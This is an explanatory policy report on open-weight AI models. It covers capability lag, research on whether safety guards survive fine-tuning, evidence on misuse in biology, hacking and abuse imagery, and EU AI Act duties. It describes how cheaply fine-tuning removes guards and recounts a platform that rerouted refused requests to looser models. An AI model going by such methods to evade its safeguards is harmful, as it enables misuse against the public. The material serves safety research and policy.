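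Older estimates of the lag were longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows a lag of about a year on the same index, using data from 2025, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites estimates of 6 to 12 months. The lag also fell in UK AISI's own tests of cyber skills. It was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, but only 4 to 7 months in 2026. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but on long simulated attacks it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

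The lag also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test in which models reason about photographs of furniture assembly. A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability if closed models have just improved a great deal. For example, two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in cyber skills that UK AISI has recorded.

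Kimi K3 came out three months later and still trailed the leading models. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On a set of 41 real software flaws, it never achieved the most serious result, running any code on the target, while the best models did so on 20 on average. But CAISI reports that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and concludes that the model can attack small and weakly defended company networks by itself once it is inside.

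These comparisons use the largest open-weight models, which most people can't run at home. Epoch AI's figures also include a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Alibaba released in February 2026. It has 35 billion parameters, so a 4-bit copy would take 17.5 GB and fit on a good home computer. Its score of 144.9 is between those of Claude Opus 4 (143.4) and OpenAI's o3 (147.3), two leading closed models from the spring of 2025. A person limited to this model would have been about ten months behind when it came out, rather than four.

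That estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI gives a range of 141 to 151 for the score, and it tested the version that Alibaba hosts, which may be better than a compressed download. A $400 laptop couldn't hold even this model, so someone using one would be further behind. But the score is far above the original GPT-4's 126, and GPT-4 was the leading model of early 2023.

Large open-weight models also lose their advantage over small ones quickly. In July 2025 Alibaba released a 235-billion-parameter model that needs about 118 GB of memory at 4 bits and scores 145.8 on the same index. Seven months later, Qwen 3.5 Flash scored within a point of that using less than a sixth of the memory.

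## Can guards be built that survive modification?

Ordinary safety training is easy to undo because it leaves a model's knowledge in place. To build stronger guards, some developers filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, while others train a finished model to forget a subject or to resist later fine-tuning. Filtering has generally lasted longer in tests, but undoing it still costs less than $100 in computing for someone who has suitable texts to train on. Guards added to finished models have usually failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each of which adjusts the weights once.

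### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on models they trained from scratch. They filtered out biology related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself, so that they could study the method without handling dangerous information. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. By the rule for training compute, that is about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of what DeepSeek-V3 took.

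The filter works in two stages. A program searches every document for words on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from specialist papers. About 92 per cent of the documents contain fewer than two of these words and go straight into the training data. A small model then checks whether the rest are about the dangerous subject, because a word such as "pathogen" also appears in harmless texts. Filtering took 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the main model. It ran for a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 per chip-hour.

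For most of the training, O'Brien and colleagues used a cruder filter. They dropped every document the blocklist flagged, about one in twelve, because they preferred removing too much to removing too little.

The unfiltered model answered about half the questions correctly on a standard test of this knowledge. But the test was a poor one, since always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, so the researchers discarded questions that models could guess from the answers alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models had no measurable loss in general knowledge, everyday reasoning or reading comprehension.

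The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back. They fine-tuned the filtered models on biology text for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, and found them more than ten times as resistant as models with the best guards added after training. The step and token counts are the length of the experiment, so they don't show exactly when the guard fails. Fine-tuning on unrelated text restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid one of the guards added after training. Filtering therefore protects well against users who weaken a model by accident.

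Filtering pretraining data protects less well against someone who deliberately tries to undo it. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not a large amount of fine-tuning data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of one such fine-tuning run at about $50, if the attacker already has the right texts and knows how to train a model.

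Finding the texts could be the harder part. The collection that O'Brien and colleagues used cost its makers more than $200,000, including its test questions. O'Brien's team guesses that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help to assemble something similar, and that truly dangerous material would be even harder to collect. Nobody has measured how good the texts have to be, so the size of this barrier is unknown.

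The models were also weak for their size and had not been trained to follow instructions. A large model that reasons well might work out some of what the filter removed, or relearn it from fewer texts.

### When the missing material is in the prompt

A model can use information it never learned if the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only by consulting a particular scientific abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A model connected to a search engine could find such material by itself.

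This may not help a criminal much, because a person who can search for a text can also read it. But expert knowledge makes people better at searching, and the same may be true of models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that nobody had directly tested this in large models.

A technique called circuit breaking partly closes the gap. It trains a finished model so that dangerous subjects no longer produce the usual patterns of activity inside the network. Filtered models with this extra training did badly even when given text containing the answer. However, no combination of guards held when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and supplied that text.

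The researchers also taught models false biology, hoping this would interfere with learning the truth. At best, it slowed fine-tuning attacks slightly. The false documents often improved the filtered models' scores, perhaps by making the models more familiar with the subject.

### Training a finished model to forget or resist

Unlike filtering, which has to happen before pretraining, unlearning can help a developer who already has a model. In one common version, the developer fine-tunes the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces meaningless activity inside the network, while other text is processed as before. The model then answers questions on the subject badly.

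In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues proposed TAR, a method for building tamper-resistant safeguards. During training, a program repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model for harm, then adjusts the original weights so that this fine-tuning achieves less. The aim is a model that is hard to fine-tune for harm but still works normally and can still learn other things.

TAR has done poorly when other researchers tested it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Llama 3 that TAR's developers had published. After the most effective attack, its harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the ordinary version's, on a scale from 0 to 1. But even before any tampering, the protected model got only 18 per cent of the questions right on a test of general knowledge, compared with about 45 per cent for the ordinary one. About 8 points of the loss came from answers in the wrong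 format and the rest from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves, it helped slightly on one model and not at all on two others.

The likely reason, as with ordinary safety training, is that most of the knowledge is still in the model. O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which a little further training revived abilities that had seemed gone.

### How researchers measure tamper resistance

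To judge a claim that a guard survives fine-tuning, readers need to know how hard the testers tried to break it, what they counted as broken, and whether the model was still useful afterwards. Hossain and colleagues specify all three. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 models, including five with added guards, and usually tried 40 variations of each attack. A program scored answers to harmful requests on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answers were. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on the general knowledge test.

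That last condition excludes models that agree to everything but know very little. Without it, the search for the most harmful version of one model chose a version whose knowledge score had fallen from 59 to 18 per cent. Such a model looks dangerous if judged by its refusal rate, but it would be much less useful to a criminal.

All 21 models failed. The guards made little difference, and the most effective attack on each model produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but trials on models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters gave similar results. The tests covered guards that make a model refuse, but not filtering.

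Earlier claims of success were hard to compare because each team chose its own attacks and scoring methods. Many teams had tested their guards against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues found that one guard, called Booster, cut an attacked model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attack was short and used mostly harmless examples. Against a full-strength attack, every version of the guard left scores of at least 0.82. A guard like this might help a company that controls how customers fine-tune its hosted model, but not the developer of an open-weight model.

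*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that developers of guards often claimed resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while outside teams broke even the best guards within several hundred training steps. One step can process many examples, so the difference is smaller than it looks. Still, outside testers kept finding that guards were weaker than their makers had claimed, even those designed specifically to resist tampering.

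### Stronger forms of filtering

Research in 2026 has mostly tried to improve pretraining. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. If a news article contains two sentences on medicine, a document-level filter has to either keep them or discard the whole article. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

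Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents gave a ratio of only about 30. An attacker could undo the guard with less than 7,000 times the computing, because fine-tuning builds on what the model has already learned about language and much else. In the fine-tuning test, the filtered model needed 13 times as much medical text to catch up as a model protected by unlearning. A model trained with whole-document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much, far below the tenfold advantage O'Brien and colleagues found, so the benefit of this kind of filtering seems to depend a lot on the experiment.

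Rathi and Radford also tested the common worry that filtering leaves a model too ignorant of a subject to learn to refuse questions about it. After being trained to refuse medical questions, models whose training data had single words filtered out refused them twice as often as unfiltered models did, and still answered ordinary questions. Models whose training data had whole documents filtered out often refused both kinds of question.

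In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) followed every 50 ordinary steps of pretraining with one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents that a filter had removed, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical text it took to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one. The table gives the results.

| Model size (parameters) | Whole documents filtered | Words and phrases filtered | Documents filtered, then unlearning | Documents filtered, with suppression during pretraining |
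|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 230,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

For the largest model, suppression made the guard about 20 times as hard to undo as filtering alone, with little harm to general ability. But by the rule for training effort, processing 2.09 million tokens takes only about 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP, or less than a minute on one H100. The advantage of suppression grew with model size, but DeepSeek-V3 is about 650 times larger than the biggest model in this experiment, and nobody knows whether the trend continues that far.

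The table also shows that the results depend heavily on how failure is defined. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, filtering whole documents failed after 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues reported resistance up to 305 million. Glarou and Jaggi counted a guard as undone once the model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested models with questions about biology. When models were tested on medical questions instead, suppression kept its advantage over ordinary filtering for much longer. The two studies also differed in subject and model size, so neither figure can be used to predict how long filtering would last in a leading model.

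Another technique confines the unwanted knowledge to a small part of the network during pretraining, so the developer can remove that part before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this produces two models from one training run. The developer could publish the version without the knowledge and offer the complete one only to trusted users, such as vaccine researchers.

### Models released with filtered data

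Several developers have released models trained on partly filtered data. Such filtering is most common in specialised biological models, which are trained on genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

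Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from UK AISI, tested whether filtering viral proteins out of the training data holds up against fine-tuning. They trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without those proteins. Filtering made the larger models worse at tasks involving viruses and left their other abilities almost unchanged. Most of the loss was on tasks involving one family of viruses, and filtering had almost no effect on some others. Fine-tuning then restored the lost ability. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, or $47 to $79, and made the model slightly worse at other proteins. The cost rose with the size of the model, but biological models are usually much smaller than leading language models.

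Developers of language models, including Meta and Google, also filter their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues found that developers who mention filtering for harmful content don't say precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these filters make the models harder to modify. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites evidence that filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss.

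Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The fine-tuned model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI concluded that even with its best training methods, gpt-oss-120b stayed below the level the company treats as highly capable in these fields. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well.

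This is evidence about the model's abilities, not the strength of its guards. OpenAI judged the release acceptable because its own staff couldn't make the model dangerous enough to rule it out. A more capable model might fail the same test. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

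### Which harms filtering can prevent

Filtering training data works best on precise factual knowledge that comes from a limited set of documents, which includes much of the biology behind a biological weapon. A model is unlikely to guess the details of a laboratory procedure, and it doesn't need them for ordinary tasks such as writing letters or translating French.

The filter also has to be broad. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* finds more durable results when developers remove material on a whole scientific field than when they target a niche topic. However, broad filtering harms legitimate users more. In the experiments with medicine, the models also became somewhat worse at biology because the two subjects overlap so much. A filtered model would be less useful to a hospital laboratory or a vaccine company, which might then choose an unfiltered one.

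Filtering does little about behaviour that takes no special knowledge, such as writing abuse or agreeing to harmful requests. A model can write a convincing fraudulent email with the same skills it uses for an honest one. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which developers filtered out toxic text and then added safety training. The resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones, perhaps because a model needs some abusive text in its training data to recognise abuse.

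Hacking ability is harder to filter out. It depends partly on facts about particular flaws, which a developer could remove, but also on the ability to read code, spot mistakes and work through a long task. Programmers want all of these abilities, and repairing software requires finding the same flaws as attacking it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats as an open question whether filtering can separate the ability to attack software from the ability to repair it. Even if filtering removed the facts, a model with strong general coding skills could probably read about a flaw and work out the rest, so filtering looks like a poor defence here.

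### Could a law require durable guards?

A law requiring developers to release only models with durable guards would need a standard that developers can meet and inspectors can test. No published method for building guards that rely on refusal comes close to meeting such a standard, since all 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested failed. If a law required these guards to survive determined fine-tuning, it would in effect ban the release of any model capable enough to be covered.

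A standard for biological knowledge is more realistic, but the threshold is hard to choose. Filtering might let a model pass a test that allows 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, which costs about $50 in computing. A standard set at that level would stop accidents and casual misuse, but not a patient attacker with good training texts. A legal threshold of $10,000 of fine-tuning would offer more protection, but no developer has shown that a guard can meet it.

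Tamper resistance would also be difficult to test, because there is no agreed method and results depend heavily on the attacks that the testers choose. Tests can prove that a guard is weak, but not that it will withstand attacks that weren't tried. Developers could train a model to withstand the official test while leaving it open to other attacks, so an inspector would have to keep some attacks secret and change them often.

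A developer may not learn that its filter was inadequate until pretraining is over, and correcting it could mean repeating pretraining, which would cost millions of dollars for a model like DeepSeek-V3. Companies that build on someone else's base model could meet a filtering requirement only if the original developer had met it.

Legislators could more easily require particular precautions than a particular result. A law could require developers to filter specified biological material from training data and disclose how they did it, which would add little to the cost of training. It could also require them to try to make a model harmful by fine-tuning it before release, then report what it can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. An inspector would need only the weights to repeat that test. Smaller developers might need outside help, since the test requires specialists in biology, hacking and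 AI. Legislators would still have to decide how dangerous a modified model may be before its developer must keep the weights private.

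## How much harm do unguarded models add?

Since removing guards is cheap, the case for restricting open-weight models depends largely on how much harm unguarded copies cause. The clearest harm so far is AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery, which offenders make mostly with modified open-weight image models. The evidence that unguarded models help people make weapons is weaker. In the largest public trial of its kind, novices with AI models completed a set of virology tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and too few people finished the tasks to rule out a benefit.

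### What to compare a model with

The usual measure is marginal risk, the harm that a released model adds beyond what people could already do without it. A model that only provides information found in chemistry textbooks adds little, although it may save someone time.

How much harm an unguarded model adds depends on what people could use instead. A capable model can offer much more than a search engine or a textbook, because it can answer follow-up questions and apply general advice to a particular problem. It adds less for someone who can trick an equally capable closed model into answering, at least until the company notices. The difference is usually smallest between a new open-weight model and the best open-weight model already published.

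Comparing each new open-weight model only with earlier ones can be misleading. If each is 5 per cent more capable than the one before, no single release adds much, but after ten releases the best model is 63 per cent more capable. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level. They advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, meaning all the harm a model could do regardless of what else is available.

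### Willing to answer, or able to help

How much someone gains by removing a model's guards depends on whether refusals or a lack of skill had limited the model. OpenAI's August 2025 worst-case study of gpt-oss contains examples of both.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, who could improve an existing model but not build one like it from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they made a version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused, and others trained to be as good as possible at biology or hacking.

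Refusals made a big difference to scores on one test that asks for long written answers about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it always refused. The version trained for misuse did better than human experts, who scored about 20 per cent. Even after the extra training, the model was worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The released gpt-oss never refused a task in the hacking tests, so the extra training had no refusals to remove, and it made no clear difference to the model's scores. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or abandoned promising approaches. In simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor OpenAI's closed model o3 completed an attack without hints.

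### How gpt-oss compared with other models

Wallace and colleagues estimated the marginal risk in biology by comparing the altered gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a version of o3 that didn't refuse.

The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical know-how and lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped to run four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 on these and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

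Its lead over the other open-weight models was mostly small. It roughly tied with Kimi K2 on practical know-how, and the differences on the questions about biological threats were within the margin of error. It was clearly ahead on questions about failed experiments. Specialists had based these questions on 52 laboratory procedures that don't appear online. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release added minimal risk.

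OpenAI gave the extra training only to its own model. The other open-weight models would probably have improved with it too, so the study may overstate gpt-oss's lead. It may also understate what gpt-oss can do, because the researchers had limited training data and used fairly simple tools.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judged that gpt-oss stayed below the level the company calls "High", at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. But a month earlier, the company had begun treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open-weight models might reach that level if progress continued at a similar pace. All the models they compared are now more than a year old, so the result is poor evidence about the open-weight models of 2026.

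### A laboratory trial with novices

Written tests measure what a model knows, but making a biological weapon also takes delicate laboratory work, and some of that skill is hard to put into words. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help people do such work.

In one trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. About half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The trial measured marginal risk directly because the comparison group had search engines, videos and online textbooks.

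The tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The participants got no instructions, so they had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list. The main measure was the share of participants who completed three core tasks. The table compares the result with the researchers' planning assumptions and with predictions from subject specialists and highly accurate forecasters.

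| Share completing the core tasks | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Predicted by specialists and forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The work was much harder than expected, and with only nine successes in total, chance could easily hide an effect. The confidence interval is wide enough that AI models might have cut the success rate to a quarter or raised it 2.6-fold. Hong and colleagues calculate that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

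AI models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Combining all five tasks in the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI assistance makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned analysis.

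Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Trained biologists could catch such mistakes and might gain more from AI, so the trial is a poor guide to the risk they pose. The trial also left out some of a real attacker's work, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

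None of the models in the trial was open-weight, but Qwen 3.5 Flash, which fits on a good home computer, has about the same general ability as two that the participants could use, Claude Opus 4 and o3. If Qwen is as good at biology as at other subjects, the trial is a rough guide to how much help a novice could get from a model on a home computer today. Larger open-weight models such as Kimi K3 may offer more.

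In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that leading models outperformed PhD-level experts on written tests of laboratory skill, which involved answering open-ended questions, writing procedures and working out why experiments had failed. It is unclear whether novices can use these better answers to complete laboratory work, because there seems to be no published laboratory trial with 2026 models.

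### Government tests of newer open-weight models

Government institutes have tested the newer open-weight models mainly for hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but never refused in ten tasks that required it to write exploits. A user who doesn't state a malicious purpose may therefore not need to remove the guards.

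Kimi K3 is stronger. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI notes that four closed models available to the public had already completed the same attack, the best in six or seven attempts out of ten. The simulated network had no staff defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-defended company.

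These comparisons probably understate the marginal risk of open-weight models for hacking. CAISI tested the American models with the companies' outer safeguards switched off, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. A criminal has to choose between a stronger model that may block the request and a weaker one that won't. For some attacks the weaker model will be more useful, even if it scores much lower in tests.

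In biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the result suggests that the guards are weak but doesn't show whether the model contains dangerous knowledge. CAISI also tested the model with the guards in its weights intact, and a copy without them would presumably answer more of the questions.

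### Documented misuse

The strongest evidence of actual harm concerns images. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Its sources include the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find and remove such material online.

Image models differ from the language models in the tests above, but anyone who has their weights can modify them in much the same way. Harm from images probably appeared first because the image is itself the illegal material, whereas someone who gets advice about a weapon still has to build it.

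Fraud, scams, blackmail and intimate images made without consent are also well documented, but Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe they are. They also cite AI companies' reports that criminals and government-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks.

The malicious applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub show that some people intend to use unguarded models for crime. But its figures don't show how many people used the applications or whether anyone was harmed.

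Much of the most detailed evidence of misuse concerns closed models. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its Claude models, including for scams, propaganda and surveillance. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, five cases involved research that could help develop biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic couldn't establish that they intended harm. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* adds that Anthropic found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days.

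In one of the five cases, the user reached Claude through another company's platform. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to models with looser guards. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) doesn't identify those models, so it is unclear whether they were open-weight. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator later got back in under new identities. Account bans, one of the main advantages of closed models, can therefore fail against a persistent user.

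No published count seems to sort misuse cases by type of model, so the share involving unguarded open-weight models is unknown. The known cases are also a skewed sample, because companies can monitor their hosted models but not private copies. Investigators may learn about a private copy only if they seize the computer or the offender shares the results, as happens with abuse imagery. The scarcity of known weapons or hacking cases involving open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that such use is rare.

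### Do these harms justify broad limits?

One view is that governments should act against abuse imagery and leave most open-weight models alone. The gpt-oss study found little added risk, the laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices, and Anthropic's biology cases began with a closed model. In 2024 the NTIA, an American government agency, similarly recommended monitoring open-weight models but not restricting them. Laws against abuse imagery or the tools for making it would also affect far fewer legitimate users than general limits on open weights.

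Broad limits could weaken defenders too. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the signatories of the July 2026 open letter made this argument. They accept that open-weight models carry real risks but say defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack supports their argument. Days after the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. He also has a commercial interest, because Anthropic sells closed models.

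The opposing view is that waiting for proof of harm leaves too little time to respond. UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as a window in which defenders can prepare. In hacking, that window is now four to seven months, and a law usually takes longer than that to pass. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made their large advances in April 2026. If the same lag applied to them, comparable open-weight models would appear between August and November 2026. UK AISI warns that its results can't predict whether open-weight developers will match those advances, and Kimi K3 had not done so in July.

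Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The evidence on abuse imagery is already strong enough to justify narrow rules. Models are clearly becoming more capable at hacking and biology, but there is little direct evidence of harm from unguarded copies in those areas. That supports testing altered versions before release more than a general ban. The case for keeping weights private would be much stronger if a trial showed that a model of similar ability helped novices in the laboratory, or if an unguarded copy could break into well-defended networks.

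Closed models usually reach a given ability before open-weight models do, so a laboratory trial with the best closed model could give early warning of what open-weight models might soon make possible, but only if the results came quickly. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. That delay of almost six months is about as long as UK AISI found open-weight models lagged behind closed ones in hacking, so open-weight models could catch up with the tested models before the results appeared.

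## What do European and Chinese law require of open-weight models?

Neither the EU nor China generally forbids developers from publishing weights. The EU's AI Act gives developers light duties for most open-weight models and heavier ones for the most capable, but it almost never applies to the people who remove the guards. China's rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public there, and only indirectly to published weights.

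### What the EU asks of every developer

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A general-purpose model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. That is hard to test, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose, as a rough rule, if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Training Arcee's Trinity Large took about 13 times that much compute.

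The duties fall on the model's provider, usually the company that developed it and first made it available in the EU. The company counts as the provider wherever it is based, even if it gives the model away. If it uploads the weights to a site such as Hugging Face, the company is still the provider, not the site. However, the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so it may not apply to hobbyists.

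Every provider has four main duties:

1. Keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to regulators on request.
2. Give information to companies that build products on the model.
3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the training data.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. None of these duties requires a safety guard, so a provider can publish an unguarded model and still comply, unless the model poses systemic risk.

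Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What the open-source exemption removes

The European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the Act's text, exempts some open models from the first two duties. To qualify, the developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information on its design and use. Qualifying developers also don't need a representative in the EU. The duties on copyright and training data still apply, because published weights reveal little about the data used to train them.

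Many open-weight models don't qualify, because the licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. Research-only licences fail this test, as do licences that require companies with very many users to get separate permission. Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 requires this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

A developer can take some safety measures and still qualify for the exemption. It can check who users are before they download the model, provided the checks don't discriminate unfairly, and it can prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety.

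Whether a licence could forbid people to remove guards is less clear. Under the guidelines, a licence may set safety limits on how people use a model, but people should be free to alter it. A developer that banned the removal of guards might therefore lose the exemption, though it would then have to do little more than provide the extra documentation and appoint a representative.

### Why the exemption ends for systemic-risk models

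The Act requires less paperwork for published models because anyone can inspect them. This exemption doesn't apply to systemic-risk models, because publishing a dangerous model's weights doesn't make it safer.

Providers of these models have all the ordinary duties and must also test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model among the risks that the Commission has in mind.

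DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, is roughly 3 per cent below the 10^25 at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The guidelines also count the computing used for training after pretraining and for generating private training data, even data the developer later discarded. This extra computing could take the model over the threshold.

Other details make the threshold easier to avoid. A developer's estimate is allowed to be wrong by up to 30 per cent. A developer that trains a new model on a stronger model's outputs also doesn't have to count the computing that went into the stronger model. It may have to count the computing used to generate those outputs, but this is usually far smaller, so a capable model could stay below the threshold.

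The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model if it is capable or influential enough. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it is not among the most advanced. Developers of open-weight models could point out that their models trail the best closed ones by a few months, although the Commission would look at test results as well as computing. It won't accept a model's guards as a reason to exempt it, which makes sense when people can remove them so cheaply.

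The safety duties will usually not apply to image models. The guidelines estimate that one image model with a billion parameters took about 10^23 FLOP to train, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. Yet the clearest harm so far, synthetic child sexual abuse imagery, comes mostly from modified image models. The EU has addressed part of this problem with a separate ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate such imagery or sexual images of people without their consent.

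### What the Code of Practice asks of a company that publishes weights

The Act describes the safety duties only in general terms. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. When these providers assess a model, they should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, what software people may combine it with and what computing power is available to run it.

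The Code comes closer than any other EU text to requiring guards that survive modification. Signatories agree to make their safety measures as robust against attacks, including fine-tuning attacks, as their release plans for the model require. This commitment matters most for models whose weights are published.

But the Code doesn't define "enough". It doesn't specify how many training steps or how large an attacker's budget a guard must withstand, or what failure rate is acceptable. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can challenge them. The Act itself doesn't explicitly require tamper resistance.

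A signatory to the Code must not put a model on the market if it judges the systemic risks unacceptable. A company that wants to publish weights could try to build durable guards or show that the risks are acceptable even without them. OpenAI took the second approach with gpt-oss. That approach is also more realistic at present, because guards added to finished models have done badly in tests. A company that could do neither would have to keep the weights private, at least for a time. The Code mentions delayed publication of weights as one possible safety measure.

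Signatories must also protect a model against theft, but only until they publish or delete its weights. They don't have to protect a model that is less capable than one already available for download.

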